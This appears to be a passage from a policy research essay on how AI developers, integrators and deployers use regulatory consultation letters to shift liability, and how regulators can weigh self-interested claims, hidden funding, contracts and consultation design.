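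None of the companies discussed here is a usable example of a company that changed its place in the supply chain. Salesforce called itself an "AI developer" in 2023, and BSA added integrators to its categories in 2026, but new labels don't change what a company sells. OpenAI has changed its stance since its 2023 letter, but it was a foundation model developer throughout.

OpenAI may soon provide a better test. In May 2026 it launched a subsidiary that places engineers inside businesses that are adopting AI tools, Transformer reports. This moves part of the company towards the integrator's role, so in later letters OpenAI might be less willing to leave integrators with the loss. But it disowned the shield in the same month, so researchers would have to compare letters from well before and well after that month.

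### Rival explanations

Company size, rather than tier, may explain these stances, because the developers in the table are large companies and most of the integrators write through associations with many small members. Tier can't explain why the DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted lighter rules even for small companies that train foundation models. Large companies may also support expensive duties because small rivals will struggle to meet them. SB 315 is weak evidence of that, since its audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 3261 would have covered chatbot companies with as little as $25 million in revenue, as Cutinello reports, and Anthropic supported it. To separate size from tier, researchers need letters from small developers and large deployers. If a start-up that trains models agrees with small integrators, and a large bank agrees with Google, size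 is the better explanation.

**Home country.** European consultations attract more European companies, so differences between EU and American letters could reflect the companies' nationality, the questions they were answering, or both. Nationality could also help explain why the DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for stricter duties on developers than the App Association did. Comparing letters from American and European developers to the same docket, or from one company to several governments on the same question, would help separate these influences.

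A company facing a lawsuit has a reason not to write in a consultation letter that it can monitor its customers, because the other side's lawyers will read it. According to Transformer, the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI in May 2026 over information that ChatGPT allegedly gave the shooter. That case doesn't explain OpenAI's support for SB 3444, because the bill covered much larger disasters. Except for disasters involving weapons of mass destruction, it also applied only when a model acted without meaningful human intervention. Researchers could test the effect of lawsuits by comparing a company's letters from before and after it was sued with other developers' letters from the same period.

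Brand may also explain a company's stance. Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious developer, and its opposition to the Illinois shield suited that reputation. OpenAI's retreat followed public criticism of the bill. If reputation matters most, a company should sound more willing to accept responsibility in public than in private. Researchers could compare the two using complete papers released under freedom of information laws. Drafts and meeting notes from the Illinois talks would be especially useful, because each company knew what the other was saying in public.

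Companies may agree because one association wrote the argument for all of them. Similar wording can also come from a public document that nobody in the industry drafted. SIIA (2023), a software and information industry association, quoted OECD guidance in its letter to the US docket on AI accountability. The guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says companies should answer for AI systems "in accordance with their roles". A hospital and a model developer could both quote that phrase without speaking to each other. Text-matching software can find the overlap, but a researcher then has to trace where the words first appeared. Membership records and earlier drafts would show whether a company changed its position after its association circulated one.

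A rival explanation is that companies honestly believe what they say in consultations and are describing the limits they see in their own work. In interviews reported in *Thinking Upstream* (2023), developers high in the supply chain considered their work too general to need ethical scrutiny, while people further down felt unable to fix problems they had inherited. Companies express much the same views when they lobby. Their claims are also often true. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on any one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

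Honest belief and self-interest usually predict the same stance, so the useful cases are those where they predict different ones. Developers know more than anyone about faults that arise in training, so if they write honestly about what each company knows, they should accept responsibility for those faults despite the expense. Yet developers told the drafters of the EU's code that overfitting, one such fault, is "better mitigated downstream", which fits their interests better than their knowledge. The Federation of American Hospitals, by contrast, accepted responsibility for the care its members provide. This is evidence for honest belief, although accepting responsibility may also protect hospitals' control over medical decisions.

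Changes in contracts could distinguish more clearly between financial motive and honest belief. Suppose a developer starts promising to cover its customers' losses. It now pays for the harm even if the law holds the customer liable, but it knows no more than before about how customers use the model. If the developer stops asking for customers to be liable in its next letter, money was probably the reason it had asked. If it repeats the demand and gives the same reasons, honest belief becomes more plausible. The dates and terms of these promises, matched with letters from before and after, would be more useful evidence than another few hundred letters collected at one moment.

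A larger collection won't separate all these explanations, because there are so few foundation model developers. Saeri and colleagues found that only 15 of the 200 companies they studied develop general-purpose models. A regression estimating the effects of tier, size, country, lawsuits and reputation from 15 developers could support almost any explanation. Researchers would do better to follow the same companies over several years and record when their products, contracts and court cases change.

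## What a regulator can infer from the pattern

Regulators have to decide what to believe long before anyone can collect years of contracts and court cases. They can guess much of what companies will write. A claim that a company would make whether or not it was true is weak evidence, and a short calculation can show how weak it is.

### What one letter is worth

Suppose a regulator wants to know which tier controls a risk, such as the discharge tool leaving out allergies. It starts with no view, so it gives a 50% chance to deployers controlling the risk and a 50% chance to developers. Then a developer writes that deployers control it. In this invented example, developers write this 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, because it saves them money either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

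chance that deployers control the risk = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The letter changes the estimate by only four points. The regulator would learn much more if the developer accepted responsibility. Developers do so 20% of the time when they control the risk and 5% of the time when they don't, so acceptance would raise the chance that developers control it from 50% to 80%.

A self-interested claim can still be true. The developer's convenient claim raised the estimate slightly, so a regulator that read it and concluded the opposite would do worse than one that hadn't read the letter.

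Now suppose that a hospital also writes, and that hospitals blame developers as readily as developers blame hospitals. If each letter depends only on the facts, there are four possible outcomes:

| Developer says control lies with | Hospital says control lies with | How often this happens | Chance that deployers control the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Developers | 76% | 50% |
| Deployers | Deployers | 11.5% | 83% |
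| Developers | Developers | 11.5% | 17% |
| Developers | Deployers | 1% | 50% |

The two companies blame each other about three times in four. The regulator learns something new only when one of them doesn't blame the other.

More letters from the same tier may not help. If ten developers independently decided to blame deployers, the estimate would rise to 85%, but if they all signed one draft, it would stay at 54%. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they face the same incentives even when they write separately.

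A regulator won't know how often developers blame deployers when the claim is true (95% in the example) or when it is false (80%). Scoring letters can show how often developers do this overall, but the calculation depends on how much less often they do it when the claim is false. If the 80% were 40%, the same letter would raise the estimate to 70%. To measure both rates, researchers would need past disputes in which an investigation or a court later established who had controlled the risk.

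### Advice from people with a stake

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision maker and cares about the decision. In their model, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests become more alike.

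We can apply their model to an invented case. Deployers control some share of a risk, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The regulator wants to give deployers the same share of the duties, but the developer always wants them to have 10 points more. If the regulator believed exact figures from the developer, the developer would add 10 points to the true one, so the regulator can't believe them.

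The regulator can believe a vaguer claim. Suppose the developer says only whether the share is below or above 30%, and the regulator responds with the middle of that range, 15% or 65%. If the true share is exactly 30%, the developer would like a response of 40%, which is equally far from both. Below 30% it prefers the lower response and above 30% the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted a response only two points above the true share, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted 25 or more extra points, the regulator couldn't believe anything it said.

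Some passages in the letters may be vague because regulators wouldn't believe a precise statement about who controls a risk from a company that wants something very different from what they want. Associations have a simpler reason to be vague, since their members may disagree.

The model assumes that the regulator can't check what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Comment letters contain both statements that can be checked and statements that can't. "Deployers are best placed to manage this risk" is an opinion, but "we delete customers' prompts after 30 days" is a factual claim that an inspector could verify.

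When a regulator can verify facts, it can also learn from a company's silence. Suppose three suppliers have each tested their discharge tools on 100 patients' records, and the tools left out 2, 20 and 38 allergies. If none of them publishes, a regulator that knows the range of results will assume each tool left out the average, 20. The supplier with 2 omissions therefore gains by publishing. The regulator then assumes an average of 29 for the other two, so the supplier with 20 also gains by publishing. If the last supplier stays silent, the regulator can infer that its tool left out 38.

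The argument fails if a supplier might never have run the test, because its silence could then mean it has no results to report. OpenAI made a similar point about the EU's draft AI Act when it warned against rewarding companies for not looking for misuse. A regulator should therefore ask whether a company has run a test before asking for the results.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when they can prove what they say. A decision maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need the competition, because they can treat omissions with suspicion. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can replace some or even all of the knowledge the decision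 maker lacks.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both lean the same way, but consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, one round doesn't bring out the whole truth, though a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may. In a consultation, this would mean that a second developer's opinion adds little to the first's, while a hospital's reply to a developer could add a lot.

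### When the patient doesn't write

These results suggest that a regulator can rely on opposed letters only if both sides write and they disagree about the question the regulator is asking. At least one side must also know the relevant fact, and the regulator or the opposing side must be able to check it.

AI supply chains often don't meet these conditions. The integrator's one-page limit and the hospital's scanned form may together have caused the missing allergy, but the developer knew about neither and the hospital knew only about the form. Their letters could therefore contradict each other without revealing the cause.

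The failure is more serious when the people who bear the harm are absent. The developer and the hospital disagree about which of them should pay, but both save money if the patient goes uncompensated. Because they share that bias, by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning a regulator who has heard from one learns nothing more about compensation from the other. Suppose both know that patients seldom make a claim because nobody tells them that software drafted the summary. Neither has much reason to mention this in its letter. A patients' organisation would have a reason to mention it, but may not know that it happens.

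Some of this imbalance arises before an agency reads any letters. Fan and Yao examined 70,075 comments on 36 environmental rulemakings and found no clear sign that the type of commenter affected how an obligation changed within a single rulemaking. The differences appeared between rulemakings, with changes more often to wording than to substance where organisations made up most of the commenters. They infer that the inequality lies in who has the means to find and contest the obligations that affect them. The comparison is rough because they had to guess from each comment's title whether it came from an organisation.

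### Hidden funding

A submission from an organisation with no AI product can be stronger evidence than one from a developer, but a regulator needs to know who funds the organisation. Suppose a patients' group has an 80% chance of saying that deployers control the risk if they do, and a 20% chance of saying so if they don't. A letter from the group making that claim would raise the regulator's estimate that it is true from 50% to 80%. But if a developer pays the group, and the group then behaves as developers do, the correct estimate is 54%. A regulator that didn't know about the payment would be far too confident.

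*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) looked for this problem in American rulemaking between 2003 and 2016. It combined comments on proposed rules with tax records of donations by foundations linked to large companies. In the year after receiving a donation, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. About 10% of the average company's comments were accompanied by one from a nonprofit it had recently funded.

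Comments from a company and its recent grantee were also more similar in content than other pairs of comments on the same rule, and the similarity was greatest in the year after a donation. Bertrand and colleagues checked that the paired comments didn't use similar words to express opposite views.

Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations. Grantees may change what they write in return for money, or companies may fund organisations that already agree with them and couldn't otherwise afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues don't rule out the second, but the timing makes it harder to accept, because a company would have to fund these organisations just as a shared concern arose.

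Even honest grantees can mislead a regulator. Suppose five patients' groups think deployers control a risk, five think developers do, and only one group on each side can afford to write. If a developer pays for three more of the groups that name deployers to write, the regulator receives four letters naming deployers and one naming developers. Every group believes what it wrote, but the regulator can't see that the developer has affected which groups took part.

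Agencies appear to pay attention when a company and its recent grantee both comment on a rule. In those cases, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company. These findings cover only how the agency explained the rule, and the binding text may not have changed to match.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that American companies' politically motivated charitable giving is 2.5 times what they spend through political action committees, which fund election campaigns. The *Hall of Mirrors* data end before the recent consultations on AI, so they can't show how much AI companies give to the groups that submit responses alongside them. Some links are already public, and a regulator can take them into account. For example, member companies fund the Centre for Information Policy Leadership,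 which argued against joint controllership in Britain.

### Claims that a regulator can check

A regulator can avoid much of the guesswork by asking a company what it can see, what it can change and what its contracts allow. "Control" is too general to verify, but it usually depends on these facts.

| Claim | Evidence to request | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can't see how customers use its model | Logging settings, how long it keeps prompts, and who may read them | Whether its staff would recognise the harm |
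| The integrator can't fix a fault in the model | The settings it can change, and its record of reported faults and replies | Whether another model would have avoided the fault |
| The hospital can't assess the tool | Its test results, and any requests for information that the supplier refused | Whether a better-resourced hospital could do it |
| The cloud provider only follows instructions | Its contracts, and the occasions when it has blocked or suspended a customer | How much it could do without reading private data |

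The evidence should also show who imposed the limit. A developer that promises not to read customers' prompts can truthfully write that it doesn't see them. But it chose that limit, perhaps for good privacy reasons, and could still give customers tools to check their own use. An integrator whose supplier refuses to share test results has no such choice. A regulator should treat these two claims differently, even though a direction score counts them the same way.

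Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has already applied this approach to personal data. It looked beyond developers' description of themselves as processors and considered what their customers could understand and change. The same questions would help with safety, although different tiers of the supply chain may control different risks. For example, a developer that can cut off a fraudster may not be able to notice that a patient's allergy has been left out.

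Companies have more reason to be careful with facts than with opinions. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a federal agency can be a crime, but nobody could prosecute a company for giving the opinion that its customers are "best placed" to prevent harm.

### What companies sign

A regulator can also check a company's consultation response against its contracts, because a bad promise in a contract costs the company money. If a developer promises to cover a customer's losses from faults in its model, it probably thinks it can keep those faults rare or insure against them, though it may have made the promise only to win the sale. Either way, the promise is better evidence of the risks the developer will accept than a general statement of support for accountability.

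In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying customers of its Copilot assistants if they were sued for copyright infringement over the output, and to pay any damages, provided they used the product's built-in filters. This is consistent with the control principle, because Microsoft was accepting liability for a risk that depended partly on its own filters. The promise covered only copyright, so it wouldn't help a hospital whose patient had an allergic reaction.

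Business software contracts commonly cap a supplier's total liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. The cap in an integrator's contract with its customer can differ from the cap in its contract with the model's developer. Suppose an integrator accepts liability of up to $1 million to a hospital, but can recover no more from the developer than the $60,000 it pays in annual fees. If a fault in the model costs the hospital $800,000, the integrator pays all of it, recovers $60,000 and loses $740,000.

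The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls integrators the "squeezed middle". Their customers may make firm demands on copyright, privacy and the use of data, which integrators may be unable to pass on to the model's developer. Integrators may also fail to get enough information from the developer to satisfy customers and regulators. This fits the prediction that small integrators will want rules that contracts can't override, but the paper is advice to clients and doesn't count how many contracts contain such terms.

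A&O Shearman also reports that companies buying AI as an online service negotiate heavily over help with regulatory compliance. Their contracts often require developers to help deployers meet their own legal duties. If so, some developers have already agreed in private contracts to the information duties they resist in consultations when a draft spells out the details. A regulator could start from those clauses, since companies can hardly call a duty unworkable if they already perform it for large customers.

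Some evidence suggests that companies keep in their contracts the control that they disclaim in their consultation letters, at least for misuse. Microsoft told the EU in 2021 that suppliers often can't see what a customer is doing, yet its cloud terms now let its staff read flagged samples. Amazon reserves a similar right for some of Anthropic's models. Developers of open models may also use the licence to restrict how people use them, as the law firm notes, even though they can't watch the people who download the weights.

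These cases show that "we have no control" is usually too simple, and that a regulator should ask which uses a supplier can forbid, detect and stop. They don't prove that any company misled a regulator. Microsoft's statements are years apart, reading flagged samples is different from knowing what every customer does, and a right to forbid a use has little effect if nobody can detect that use.

No study appears to have systematically compared AI companies' letters with their contracts. This would be fairly easy for suppliers' standard terms, since many are public. For each letter, a researcher could look up the terms in force when the company sent it and record the liability cap, any indemnities, and the supplier's rights to monitor, suspend and change the service. Large customers negotiate private terms, so the standard terms would mostly show what small integrators and deployers have to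 accept.

A company might say in its consultation response that customers should be liable for misuse, while its contract also makes them pay for faults in the model. The response would then understate how much responsibility the company shifts to customers. If the contract accepts more liability than the response does, the company may be resisting a legal rule because it wants to choose which customers get the protection.

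### How often letters change rules

A misleading letter does less damage if agencies ignore it, but researchers disagree about how much influence comments have. Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later work with more data did find it. They also summarise Love's 2026 study of 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

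Love found that agencies often cite comments they then reject, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. He argues they do this to build a record that will survive a legal challenge while keeping their freedom to decide. A citation in an agency's explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company cited got what it wanted. The agency may have cited the company only because it expected the company to sue.

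*DOCKET* used a language model to compare the wording of comments and r -provisions directly, in 1,000 pairs. In 13.8% of the pairs, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that hadn't been in the proposal, and in another 15.8% the agency addressed the concern in its own words. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the remaining 35%, the comment and the provision shared a topic, but there was no sign that the comment had influenced the provision.

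Agencies adopted commenters' phrasing in 26% of the pairings with provisions added after the proposal, compared with 10.8% of the pairings with provisions they only modified. Companies may therefore have more influence where a proposal leaves something out, such as who is responsible for an AI agent that uses several companies' tools. Matching phrases don't prove that a comment caused the change, since several commenters may have used the same words or the agency may already have had the idea.

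Agencies also revise many parts of a rule that nobody commented on. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, measured this by tracking individual obligations instead of whole documents. In Fan and Yao's environmental rules, agencies revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had addressed, and within a single rulemaking the link between comments and revisions was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Whether commenters opposed or supported an obligation made little difference, as the revision rates were 62.3% and 68.3% respectively.

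Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that American agencies made changes in response to more than half of the comments that asked only for clearer wording, but significantly less often when comments asked for changes of substance. Arguments about a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. A company that wants to move a duty to another company might therefore do better by presenting its request as a clarification of who counts as a "deployer", so regulators should examine definitions closely.

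European evidence supports this. In a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) compared responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final AI Act. Ideas that respondents had expressed as workable rules, such as oversight procedures and administrative responsibilities, were more visible in the Act than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to the need to write enforceable law and doesn't claim to have measured any group's influence. But it would help companies with lawyers who can draft clauses more than patients' groups, which seldom have such lawyers.

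Most of this research concerns proposed rules. But many of the AI consultations discussed here were requests for information or led only to guidance, so there was often no binding text to compare with the letters.

### Designing a better consultation

A regulator can get more from a consultation by changing what it asks. It should put the same questions to every tier, about a specific failure, because a general question about accountability lets each company choose its own example. For the missing allergy, it could ask every organisation:

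1. Could you have detected this failure before release or during use, and what records would have shown it?
2. What could you have changed to prevent it, how quickly, and at what cost?
3. Which contract terms would have stopped you, and who wrote them?
4. What information did you need from another company, and did you ask for it?
5. Which organisation should have the duty to prevent the failure, and which should pay for the harm?

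The question about who should pay comes last so that companies describe the facts before they argue from them. Companies could submit sensitive contracts and test results in a confidential annex, along with a public summary so that companies in other tiers of the supply chain can challenge the main claims.

Each author should also state every tier it occupies, which tier earns it the most from the kind of AI in question, and who funds it. An association could attach its membership list. Nonprofits and researchers could declare grants received in the previous two years from companies with a stake in the outcome. Two years would cover the period when the link in *Hall of Mirrors* was strongest.

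Under the rules for the Paperwork Reduction Act, an American agency would probably need clearance from the White House budget office before requiring authors to supply such details for their comments to be fully considered. It could instead make the questions voluntary and publish which authors hadn't answered, so that readers could decide how much weight to give their comments.

Next, the regulator should work out who hasn't responded. If it has heard from 12 developers and no small clinics, it could interview a random sample of clinics, which would give a better picture than waiting for the one with the strongest objections to write. It could also tell each group in plain language which clauses affect it, since Fan and Yao's results suggest that many people never identify the relevant obligation.

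Patients need a different approach because many won't know that AI was involved in their care. The regulator could pay patients' organisations for their time and give them access to anonymised incident reports. It could also examine complaints, insurance claims and hospital safety records itself. These records are incomplete, but nobody wrote them to influence the consultation.

Krishna and Morgan's result supports adding a short second round in which companies can answer each other's factual claims. The US Federal Communications Commission already invites reply comments in many proceedings. If a developer says that hospitals can easily test for missing allergies, hospitals should have a chance to explain what happened when they tried. The extra round takes time and favours organisations with permanent policy staff, so the regulator could limit it to a few disputed facts and contact small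 organisations directly.

Finally, the regulator should publish the letters and its reasons. For each duty, it could state which tier it chose, which facts it relied on, how it checked them and which requests it rejected. A list of respondents or a summary of themes isn't enough, because a summary can leave out an important request, as Singapore's did with BSA's proposal on staff training. Published reasons would let a hospital see that it had lost an argument because the regulator believed a developer's claim about logs, and come back with evidence if that claim turned out to be wrong.
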